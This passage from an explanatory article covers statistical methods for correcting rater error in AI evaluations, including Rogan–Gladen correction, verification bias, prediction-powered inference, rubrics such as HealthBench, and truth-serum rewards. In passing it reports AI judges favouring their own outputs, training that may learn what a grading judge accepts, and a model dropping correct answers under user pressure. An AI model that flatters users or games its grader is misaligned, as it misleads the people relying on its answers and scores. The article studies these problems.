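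The correction estimates how many outputs in a set are good, but not which ones. In the table, an output that A approved has an 82% chance of being good (540 of 660), and one that A rejected has an 18% chance (60 of 340).

### The margin of error

A corrected figure is less certain than the approval rate it came from. The error rates are themselves estimates, and dividing by t − f magnifies every chance error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance, which in this section's terms is

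[a(1 − a)/n + s² × t(1 − t)/g + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f)/b] ÷ (t − f)².

Here a is the observed approval rate, n is the number of unchecked outputs, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the checked sample. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

Suppose A's and B's error rates were each estimated from 100 good and 100 bad gold items. The standard error of the corrected share is then 5.0 points for A and 5.5 for B. The corrected gap between them is zero, plus or minus about 14 points, whereas the uncorrected gap was 10 points, plus or minus about 4. The false gap looked quite certain, but the corrected estimate allows for a substantial difference in either direction. Rating more unchecked outputs would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of gold items.

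A medical example in Edwards and colleagues' paper shows how much a single checked case can change a corrected estimate. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The test's error rates came from another study, in which 1 of 32 uninfected women had tested positive. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that woman had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

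False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The judge recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. With those rates, an observed match rate of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but one of 5% falls to about 2%.

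The formula can also give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set of checked labels contained only three examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. No formula can correct ratings that are the same whether or not a defect is present. The AI judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) reported no defects in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23, so its ratings gave no information about how many there were.

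### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that raters make mistakes at the same rates on checked and unchecked outputs. Suppose the unchecked outputs are harder to judge, and A approves 50% of the bad ones instead of 30%. If 60% of the unchecked outputs are good, A approves 74% of them overall. The formula still uses the 30% from the checked sample and gives (74 − 30) ÷ 60, or 73%, when the true share is 60%. Unlike a negative percentage, 73% looks reasonable, so the mistake is easy to miss.

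A random sample of the same outputs prevents this, because it contains hard and easy cases in the right proportions. The risk comes from reusing gold items from an old project or choosing outputs that are easy to verify.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly reused error rates can mislead. Two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a benchmark with an answer key. Two other models then judged the answers, and Fiedler compared several ways of estimating the difference in accuracy. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points:

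| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judgments | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Gemma 3 was the more accurate model, but the judges rated Qwen 2.5 higher. Correcting with shared error rates made the error more than twice as large when Mistral Large was the judge and about 1.6 times as large when Gemma 4 was. The corrected margins of error excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen 2.5 was better. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. For Mistral Large, t − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the first estimate in the last row has a 95% interval from −63.5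 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends calculating t − f separately for each model, with a margin of error, before using the same error rates for both. A clear difference is a reason not to share the rates, but finding none is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judges' t − f did not differ detectably between models, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen 2.5 ahead with statistical confidence.

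Human raters could cause the same problem if a company measured their error rates on one AI model's outputs and applied the results to a newer model whose mistakes are harder to spot. The company should instead measure error rates for each combination of rater group, AI system and kind of task that it wants to compare, and accept that some comparisons will be inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two experimental conditions separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The paper concludes that the corrected result cannot support a headline claim.

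### Checking approvals more often than rejections

Companies have an obvious reason to check the outputs their raters approved, since those are the ones they will use. Doing so without adjusting the analysis causes verification bias. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 outputs:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Bad | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

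The rater approves 480 of the 600 good outputs, a true acceptance rate of 80%, and 120 of the 400 bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Suppose the company checks all 600 approvals but only a random tenth of the rejections, 12 good outputs and 28 bad ones. If it counts only the checked outputs, this fairly careful rater appears to approve almost everything, with a true acceptance rate of 480 of 492, or 98%, and a false acceptance rate of 120 of 148, or 81%.

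The company can recover the right rates by counting each checked rejection ten times, because each one represents ten rejections. The 12 and 28 become 120 and 280, as in the table.

This is the simplest case of a method that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. The method assumes that, among outputs with the same rating, good and bad ones are equally likely to be checked. Random selection guarantees this. If the company instead checked 40 rejections that users had complained about, it might find that 30 were good. Counting each of the 40 ten times would then give badly wrong estimates of the true acceptance rate (62%) and the false acceptance rate (55%).

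If the company knows why it checked some outputs more than others, it can calculate the weights separately for each category of output. If it checked more long answers, for example, the categories would be long approvals, short approvals, long rejections and short rejections. The assumption is then easier to believe because it has to hold only within each category, but every category needs some checked outputs.

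Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who had each taken three screening tests for prostate cancer. Doctors offered a biopsy to men with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men whose tests were all negative, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged a possible tumour. The Begg–Greenes method would have to use that one man, who was not chosen at random, to estimate how many of the other 220 had cancer. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to verify a random share of the negatives.

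Weighting removes the bias but leaves much uncertainty when the sample of rejections is small. With 12 good outputs among 40 checked rejections, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 87%. Splitting the same 640 checks into 320 approvals and 320 rejections would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points either way.

Very careful raters are harder to measure, because they reject few good outputs. If only 10 of the 400 rejections were good, checking a random tenth would miss all 10 about 35% of the time, and the rater would appear to approve every good output. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation study of cases like this, with few false negatives. Checking more rejections makes this error less likely.

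### When simply counting is better

If the company has verified a random sample, it can estimate the share of good outputs from that sample alone. If 120 of 200 checked outputs are good, the estimate is 60%. The ratings are worth including only if they make that estimate more precise.

The Rogan–Gladen correction often gives a less precise estimate than the audit alone. For a rater like A and an audit of 200 outputs out of 10,000, counting the good outputs in the audit gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while the correction gives 4.5. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better. If half of the outputs are good and the rater is equally accurate on good and bad ones, that accuracy has to exceed about 85%. None of the seven AI judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the corresponding condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

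Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the audit and the ratings together. It starts from the share of good outputs in the audit and adjusts for signs that the audited outputs were unusual. Suppose 116 of the 200 audited outputs are good, or 58%. Group A approved 64% of those 200 but 66% of the 9,800 others, which suggests that the audit happened to include slightly worse work. The estimate is therefore

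58% + (66% − 64%) = 60%.

A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a number that reflects how informative the ratings are. For A that number is about 0.63, so the estimate becomes 59.3%. If the ratings were uninformative, the number would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the simple count. PPI++ is safer than the Rogan–Gladen correction when raters are poor, because the Rogan–Gladen correction then divides by a tiny t − f. For A, the PPI++ estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, the same as a simple count of about 320 verified outputs would have.

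The method also works for scores. For example, if raters give long answers an extra point, an analyst can subtract it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume the sampling plan does not depend on earlier ratings. A leaderboard needs a modified version if earlier votes are used to choose which models to compare next.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the share of good outputs differs between the gold items and the new outputs. Suppose half of A's gold items are good, and A approves 60% of them, 10 points too many. A then approves 84% of a new set in which 90% of the outputs are good. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 10 points and estimates 74%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (84 − 30) ÷ 60, or 90%. Lee and colleagues explain that this correction requires the rater's error rates to stay the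 same, but not the share of good outputs. If the error rates have changed too, both methods give the wrong answer.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead, giving 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8, even though the audit covered each model separately. With raters that poor, a company should verify more outputs or make a weaker claim.

### Learning about raters from other raters

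Some methods are designed to correct ratings without any verified outcomes, by comparing raters with each other. Dawid and Skene's method treats both the true answers and the raters' error rates as unknown. A common implementation starts with the majority vote on each output and calculates how often each rater agrees with that vote. It then recalculates the chance that each output is good, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and updates the raters' error rates from those chances. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing much.

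Correcting ratings this way can improve on a majority vote. Suppose two lenient raters, who each approve 90% of good programs and 60% of bad ones, approve a program. A careful rater, who approves 95% of good programs and 5% of bad ones, rejects it. A majority vote would rate the program as good, but if half of all programs are good and the raters make their mistakes independently, it has only about an 11% chance of being good.

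For scores on a scale, psychologists use models that estimate how severe each rater is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to OpenAI's data on news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The model assumes that

log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k.

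Each rater has their own thresholds, so the model can also detect a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. One rater stood out as both harsher and more likely to give middling scores.

The model T5 ranked first among the AI models in the raw averages, but after the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The severe rater had scored one of these two models, which may have lowered its raw average.

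Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the new ranking needs confirmation. They fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they could not estimate a version covering all the sources together. Comparing sources therefore assumes that the separate results share a scale. Many summaries also had only one rater. Such models need raters to score some of the same summaries, since a severe rater with good summaries can give the same scores as a lenient rater with bad ones. The study had no verified measure of quality to check whether the adjusted ranking was more accurate than the raw one.

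### A bias that every rater shares

Even with perfect overlap, ratings alone can't reveal a bias that all raters share. In the equation, adding one point to the quality of every summary and one point to the severity of every rater leaves the difference unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. The model can therefore be used to estimate whether one rater is more severe than another, but not whether the whole panel is too severe. Similarly, if every rater gives long summaries an extra point, the model's estimates of their quality will include that point.

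Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness. Suppose 60 of 100 programs work, and 20 of the 40 broken ones have neat, reassuring comments. Every rater approves the working programs and those 20 broken ones, and rejects the rest. Because the raters agree completely, the method estimates that 80 programs work and that every rater is perfectly accurate.

Checking just 20 of the 100 programs at random would uncover at least one of the neat broken ones about 99% of the time. An analyst can then set the checked programs to their true answers and let the method estimate the rest. But the checked programs have to include enough of both neat and plain programs for the analyst to see that the raters' mistakes depend on the comments. Otherwise the analyst will learn only that the raters are too lenient on average, and may wrongly apply the same correction to every program.

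### How many ratings are enough?

Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for studies in which people choose the better of two models. Let the margin be the distance between the share of votes for the better model and 50%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the preference with the usual 5% significance test, a study needs about

n = 2.63 ÷ margin²

votes, not counting ties. If 56% of voters prefer one model, the margin is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 votes. At 53%, it needs about 2,900, because halving the margin quadruples the number. A study with 200 votes that finds no significant difference therefore says little about whether two models are equally good.

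Letting people run code doesn't remove the problem. In data from BigCodeArena, where voters could try both programs, votes on 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) were within 10 points of an even split. That share is uncertain because some pairs had as few as 10 votes. With 10 votes, a pair in which 70% of people prefer one model would fall within that range about a third of the time, and an evenly matched pair would fall outside it about as often. Wilson Lee suggests that voters also weigh qualities such as readability and design, which running a program doesn't settle.

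Raters' mistakes increase the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy. For groups A and B, t − f is 0.6, so a true 10-point difference between two AI systems appears as only a 6-point difference in approvals. Detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many ratings as it would with perfect raters, even if the company knows the error rates exactly.

The company must also decide whether to collect many ratings of each output or one rating each of more outputs. Suppose the true quality of outputs has a standard deviation of 1 and each rating adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the estimated average quality is 0.07 if 1,000 outputs get one rating each, but 0.12 if 100 outputs get ten each. Rating more outputs reduces the error from both rating noise and differences in quality between outputs, while rating the same outputs again reduces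 only the error from noise.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google simulations that reached a similar conclusion for some purposes. The simulations used real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective questions, with up to 500 raters per item. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when the aim was to see whether a model matched the majority vote. Capturing the range of opinion depended more on adding raters, and reliable results often required more than ten per item. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough. The simulations tested whether a comparison between models would give the same result if repeated. A repeatable result can still be biased if the raters share a bias.

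When the checked sample uses verified outcomes, its size usually matters most. Estimating a false acceptance rate of 30% to within 5 points requires about 320 bad outputs for each group of raters, and estimating it to within 10 points requires about 80. If only a tenth of the outputs are bad, a simple random sample would need about 3,200 outputs to include 320 bad ones. Checking a larger random share of the outputs that raters rejected takes fewer checks, because bad outputs are more common there, but the results then need to be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. The ratings should also come from many people in each group, because 320 judgments by three raters would mostly measure those three people's error rates.

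## What to do when no reliable check exists

Career advice, a long legal analysis and a joke are all hard to verify, but for different reasons. Career advice may take years to show results, and nobody can see what would have happened if the client had done the opposite. A lawyer could check every claim in a legal analysis, but that might cost more than the analysis is worth. A joke has no correct rating. The reason matters because some of these outputs can still be partly checked, while for others researchers can only report what people think.

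### When the result comes late or never appears

If the result is delayed, a designer can store the ratings and score them when it arrives. This works best if raters also predict something that can be checked later, such as the chance that a job seeker will be employed in a year. A company that needs an answer sooner can use an earlier result, such as the number of job interviews within three months, if its old records show that interviews predict jobs. The earlier result can still mislead, as health care costs did when they were used to measure medical need. For example, advice to apply for every vacancy might lead to more interviews but no more jobs.

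Waiting doesn't reveal what would have happened if a client had chosen differently. Suppose a nurse retrains as a programmer on a chatbot's advice and has a good job two years later. She might have done better by staying in nursing. Comparing clients who followed the advice with those who ignored it is unreliable, because the first group may have been more ambitious to begin with.

A company can instead assign comparable clients at random to one of two AI systems. If 30% of 200 clients find work with one system's advice and 24% of 200 with the other's, the difference is 6 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. With 2,000 clients in each group, the margin falls below 3 points. Even a clear difference is an average over many clients. It doesn't show whether the nurse received good advice, so it can't serve as a gold item for her case.

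### Splitting long work into claims

When checking everything is too expensive, a company can check a random sample of the claims in each document. Suppose a legal analysis contains 60 claims, of which 6 are false. Checking 10 at random would find at least one false claim about 68% of the time. If only one claim is false, the chance is 17%. Sampling therefore works well for estimating how often a system makes false claims across many documents, but it can't show that any one document is free of them.

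Asking about claims separately also addresses raters' habit of calling a summary faithful when only most of its sentences are. *Averaging Bias* tested for this habit in four collections of summaries, each with a single human label per summary. Five language models scored every sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The researchers then combined each summary's scores using either the minimum, which requires every sentence to be supported, or the mean, which gives partial credit. For a summary with two faithful sentences and one false one, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

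If raters applied the strict rule and the models made no mistakes, the human labels would match the minimum exactly, for a correlation of 1. Their correlation with the mean would be lower, for example 0.89 if every summary had three sentences and each sentence independently had an 80% chance of being faithful. So if the human labels correlate at least as well with the mean as with the minimum, the raters probably weren't applying the strict rule.

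The models make mistakes, and these hurt the minimum more because a single wrong 0 changes it completely. The researchers calculated that the test could tolerate errors on up to 17.5% of sentences in one collection, up to 32.2% in another, and any share below 50% in the other two. They then labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand and found that every model's error rate was within these limits.

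Human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two. The researchers also reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. They agreed with the models on 61 of the 78 flagged sentences.

This is good evidence that raters broke the strict rule, but it doesn't show how they broke it. A rater who tries to apply the rule but overlooks half of all false sentences will also pass answers with one error more often than answers with several. In the three-sentence example, her labels would correlate at 0.63 with the mean and 0.62 with the minimum, so the test would flag her too. If raters are averaging, the company can ask for a verdict on each sentence and apply the strict rule in software. If they are overlooking errors, they also need more time, or the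 relevant passage of the source beside each sentence.

The strict rule penalizes long documents. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, an analysis with 50 claims is entirely correct only 36% of the time. A checker who wrongly rejects 2% of true claims would fail 64% of flawless 50-claim analyses. A company should also report the share of claims that are false, and compare documents of similar length.

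Checking claims one by one also misses whatever the document leaves out. An analysis can describe ten court cases accurately and omit the one that decides the question. To catch that, somebody has to list in advance what a good answer should contain.

### Scoring with a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example of such a list. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth positive or negative points. A grader, usually an AI model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

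Adding points up this way lets strengths in one area make up for failures in another. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might assign 10 points to telling the user to call an ambulance and a total of 20 points to explaining causes, asking about symptoms and writing clearly. An answer that does everything except tell the user to call an ambulance would score 67%, while one that includes that advice and earns 4 other points would score 47%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, replaced this kind of scoring with a threshold rule that prevents such offsetting.

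Raters can still disagree when they judge answers against set criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in their general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Supplying missing information might reduce it. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself was unsettled. However, these problems with the conversation explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

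Developers also train models on rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer. In one version of the method, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets divided by the total weight of all of them. The researchers set the weights by hand, with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In another version, which worked better overall, an AI judge reads the criteria and gives a single score. The researchers used that version to compare different sources of criteria on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training:

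| What the AI judge used when giving rewards | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric method beat unguided scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but that test itself consists of rubrics, and GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards and marked the answers. Part of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. In separate training on science questions, the relative gain was 7% on a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

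A study from RAND, an American research organisation, seems to be evidence against splitting judgments up. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared AI graders that received a whole rubric at once with graders that received it broken into weighted criteria. GPT-4o's scores for student essays differed from experts' scores by an average of 11.9% of the scale with the whole rubric and 15.5% with the separate criteria. For responses to harmful requests, the differences were 10.5% and 19.6%.

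In that study, Dev and colleagues compared graders against the experts' overall scores. If experts let good paragraphs make up for bad ones, a grader that does the same will look more accurate than one that applies every criterion strictly. They also tuned the weights of the separate criteria on artificial examples, which may explain some of the extra error. Their result is useful to a company that wants to imitate expert graders cheaply, but it doesn't show that a single overall judgment is better at finding false claims.

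### Whose judgment goes into the criteria

A rubric can make raters more consistent, and it may have narrowed the racial gap in Quinn's grading experiment. But any bias in the criteria then affects every score.

HealthBench's criteria show how this can happen unintentionally. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to judge how well the benchmark fits Japan. The model classed 82% of the conversations as directly applicable, but only 39% of the criteria. People everywhere ask about similar illnesses, but the right answer depends on local medicines, guidelines and emergency numbers.

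In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) worked with Japanese physicians to adapt 79 of the conversations, and compared the new criteria with a plain translation. Where the text of a criterion had changed, 17.7% of verdicts on AI answers changed too, compared with 7.3% when the grader simply marked the same answers again. Yet the 18 models ranked similarly under both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A company that looked only at the rankings would miss that the translated criteria sometimes penalised advice that was correct in Japan.

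The physicians started from drafts by GPT-5.5 and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The drafts may have been good, since independent reviewers who didn't know where each criterion came from approved 93.6% of them. The physicians may also have accepted the priorities built into the original benchmark. To find out, a company could ask two groups to write criteria for the same questions without seeing each other's work, then score the same answers with both sets. If the two sets produce different winners, the result depends on who wrote the criteria.

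The weights in a rubric matter as much as the wording of its criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean undergraduates graded 6 student essays and 24 AI essays on a 100-point rubric. The AI essays scored higher in total, mainly because of their organisation and formal features. The student essays did best or tied for best on creativity and natural phrasing, where the graders agreed least. A rubric with more points for creativity could have put the student essays ahead.

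Even objective criteria don't prevent bias in an AI grader. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. Among programs that failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass one it had written as one written by an unrelated model. About 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. On HealthBench, however, models' preference for their own answers shifted scores by up to 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the preference just as strong without a rubric, so removing the criteria doesn't help. Using a grader from a different developer, or several graders, reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

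### Paying for honest answers

When a question has no answer key, a company can't pay raters for being correct. It can still discourage them from hiding their opinions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person two questions: what they think, and what share of other people will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

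where the average is geometric, meaning that it multiplies the predictions instead of adding them. The score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. Respondents lose a little for inaccurate predictions.

Suppose ten raters say whether an AI's joke is funny. The four who find it funny each predict that 50% of raters will agree with them. The other six each predict that 25% will find it funny:

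| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 40% | 33% | +0.193 | −0.020 | +0.173 |
| Not funny | 60% | 64% | −0.061 | −0.054 | −0.115 |

The minority scores higher here because more people found the joke funny than expected. If one of the four had said "not funny" to fit in, her answer would have scored 0.093 instead of 0.193.

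One of the six would also have scored higher by saying "funny", but she couldn't have known that. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) reports Prelec's explanation that people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it. Each rater should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common her opinion is. Under one assumption about how jokes vary, which fits the predictions above, someone in a large group who doesn't find the joke funny can expect to score +0.06 for saying so and −0.62 for saying it is funny. Someone who does find it funny can expect +0.21 for honesty and −0.34 for lying.

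The calculation never uses a correct answer, so it rewards honest reports whether or not they are true. Suppose 90 of 100 raters believe a flawed legal analysis is sound, and everyone predicts that 85% will say so. The 90 each score 0.06 for their answer, while the 10 who noticed the flaw each score -0.41. A rater who honestly dislikes answers in African American English would also have no reason to change her ratings.

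With this method, honesty is a rater's best strategy only if there are many other raters who are honest and start from similar assumptions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) applied the method to an AI model instead of people in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They sampled several answers to each question from the model and rewarded them with Prelec's score. Before training, the model changed its answer to a true-or-false question 23% of the time when a user pressed it to, compared with 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training used no correct answers. The model could probably answer many of the questions correctly before training but switched to wrong answers under pressure. Rewarding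 human raters with the same score might likewise lead those who hide what they know to report it.

### Disagreement that belongs in the data

Even when raters answer honestly, some will disagree. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that researchers are wrong to assume every item has one true label. As Borgohain and Mariathas summarise the argument, disagreement comes from ambiguous material, incomplete instructions and differences between people. A single majority label hides all of this. If 45% of raters find a joke cruel, a label of "not cruel" omits information the company would want.

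Jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose whose ratings count. A model learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new item. The developer then sets the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, or a majority of people targeted by a certain kind of abuse. The system fills the seats with people from the dataset who fit and combines their predicted ratings. In the researchers' study, the juries that practitioners designed changed 14% of the classifications.

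Some disagreement among raters is error or prejudice. A rater may call a comment harmless because he doesn't recognise an insult, or rude because of the writer's dialect. Always counting his rating would preserve the mistake.

Designers can test whether ignorance or prejudice explains a gap between two groups' ratings without knowing the right rating. If giving everyone the missing information, such as the meaning of a slang term, closes the gap, it came from ignorance and the first ratings shouldn't count. If a group's ratings change when the same remark appears under a different name, the group is reacting to the author. A gap that survives both tests is more likely to reflect different values, though neither test can rule out a prejudice against the content itself. Whether ratings based on such a prejudice should count is a moral decision. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have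 true answers, but even if they do, a company has no accepted procedure for establishing them.

### Choosing whose views count for how much

Every panel gives weights to groups, even if nobody chose them. HUMAINE found that model rankings shift with age, so consider an invented comparison in which 64% of raters under 35 prefer assistant X to assistant Y, compared with 50% of those aged 35 to 54 and 38% of those aged 55 and over. The overall result depends on the mix:

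| Panel | Under 35 | 35 to 54 | 55 and over | Share preferring X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers who volunteered | 60% | 30% | 10% | 57% |
| Equal weight for each group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 51% |
| A country's adults | 30% | 30% | 40% | 49% |
| Customers of a pension service | 10% | 20% | 70% | 43% |

Each person's preference is the same in every row. X wins clearly among the volunteers and loses clearly among the pension customers, and both results are right for their own group. Weighting the groups equally isn't neutral either, because it gives a small group as much say as a large one.

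The company should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results, based on who will use the product. It should also publish each group's preference so that others can apply different weights. Weighting can't make up for missing raters. If 1,000 volunteers include only 100 people aged 55 and over, raising that group's weight to 40% makes the whole panel about as precise as 490 people with the right mix of ages.

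### How bias moves out of sight

A company may decide to rate only what it can check. A tutoring company, for example, could score its chatbot on whether each fact is correct and stop asking whether the explanation suits a beginner. Its scores would become more reliable, but someone would still decide how the chatbot explains things, and the ratings would not show whether that choice favoured some pupils over others.

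Dropping criteria on which raters disagree has the same effect. Pombal and colleagues found that AI judges' preference for their own outputs was particularly strong on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and they suggest using disagreement between judges to flag such criteria. Removing all the flagged criteria would reduce the measured bias, but in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, physicians also disagreed more than usual about emergency referrals (25.8%) and about whether an answer should ask for more context (30.0%). A benchmark limited to criteria with high agreement could therefore omit much of what matters for patient safety. It would be better to have more raters score the flagged criteria and to report those results separately.

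Doing well on gold items also doesn't show that a rater is unbiased about taste. Suppose a panel has 50 engineers and 50 other people. Of the engineers, 70% prefer short answers, compared with 30% of the others, so the panel is evenly split. The company then keeps only raters who pass a test with known answers to programming questions, which leaves 45 engineers and 15 others. If passing the test has nothing to do with taste within each group, 60% of the remaining raters prefer short answers. The company has shifted the panel toward the engineers' taste, even if it believes it has only removed careless raters.

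Gold items are still the right way to choose raters for programming questions. For matters of taste, the company can keep everyone who passes a simple attention check and test for bias by randomly varying labels or authors' names.

### What may still be claimed

| Why no check exists | Example | What to do | What the study may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result comes too late | Career advice | Record predictions now, use an earlier result that has predicted the final one, and score the ratings later | Raters expect the advice to work, or it improved the earlier result |
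| Nobody observed the alternative | The advice not taken | Randomly assign comparable people to different systems | One system's advice worked better on average, but not that a particular person got good advice |
| Checking costs too much | A long legal analysis | Check a random sample of claims, and use a rubric to look for omissions | An estimated share of claims is false, within a margin of error, but not that an unchecked document is correct |
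| No agreed truth exists, but there is a written standard | A moral judgment under a company's policy | Publish the criteria, their weights and who wrote them, and compare them with criteria from another group | The answer meets this standard, but not that the standard is right |
| No truth or standard exists | Humour | Reward honest reports, vary labels at random, and publish each group's ratings and weight | A certain share of a certain panel preferred the output, but not that it is better |
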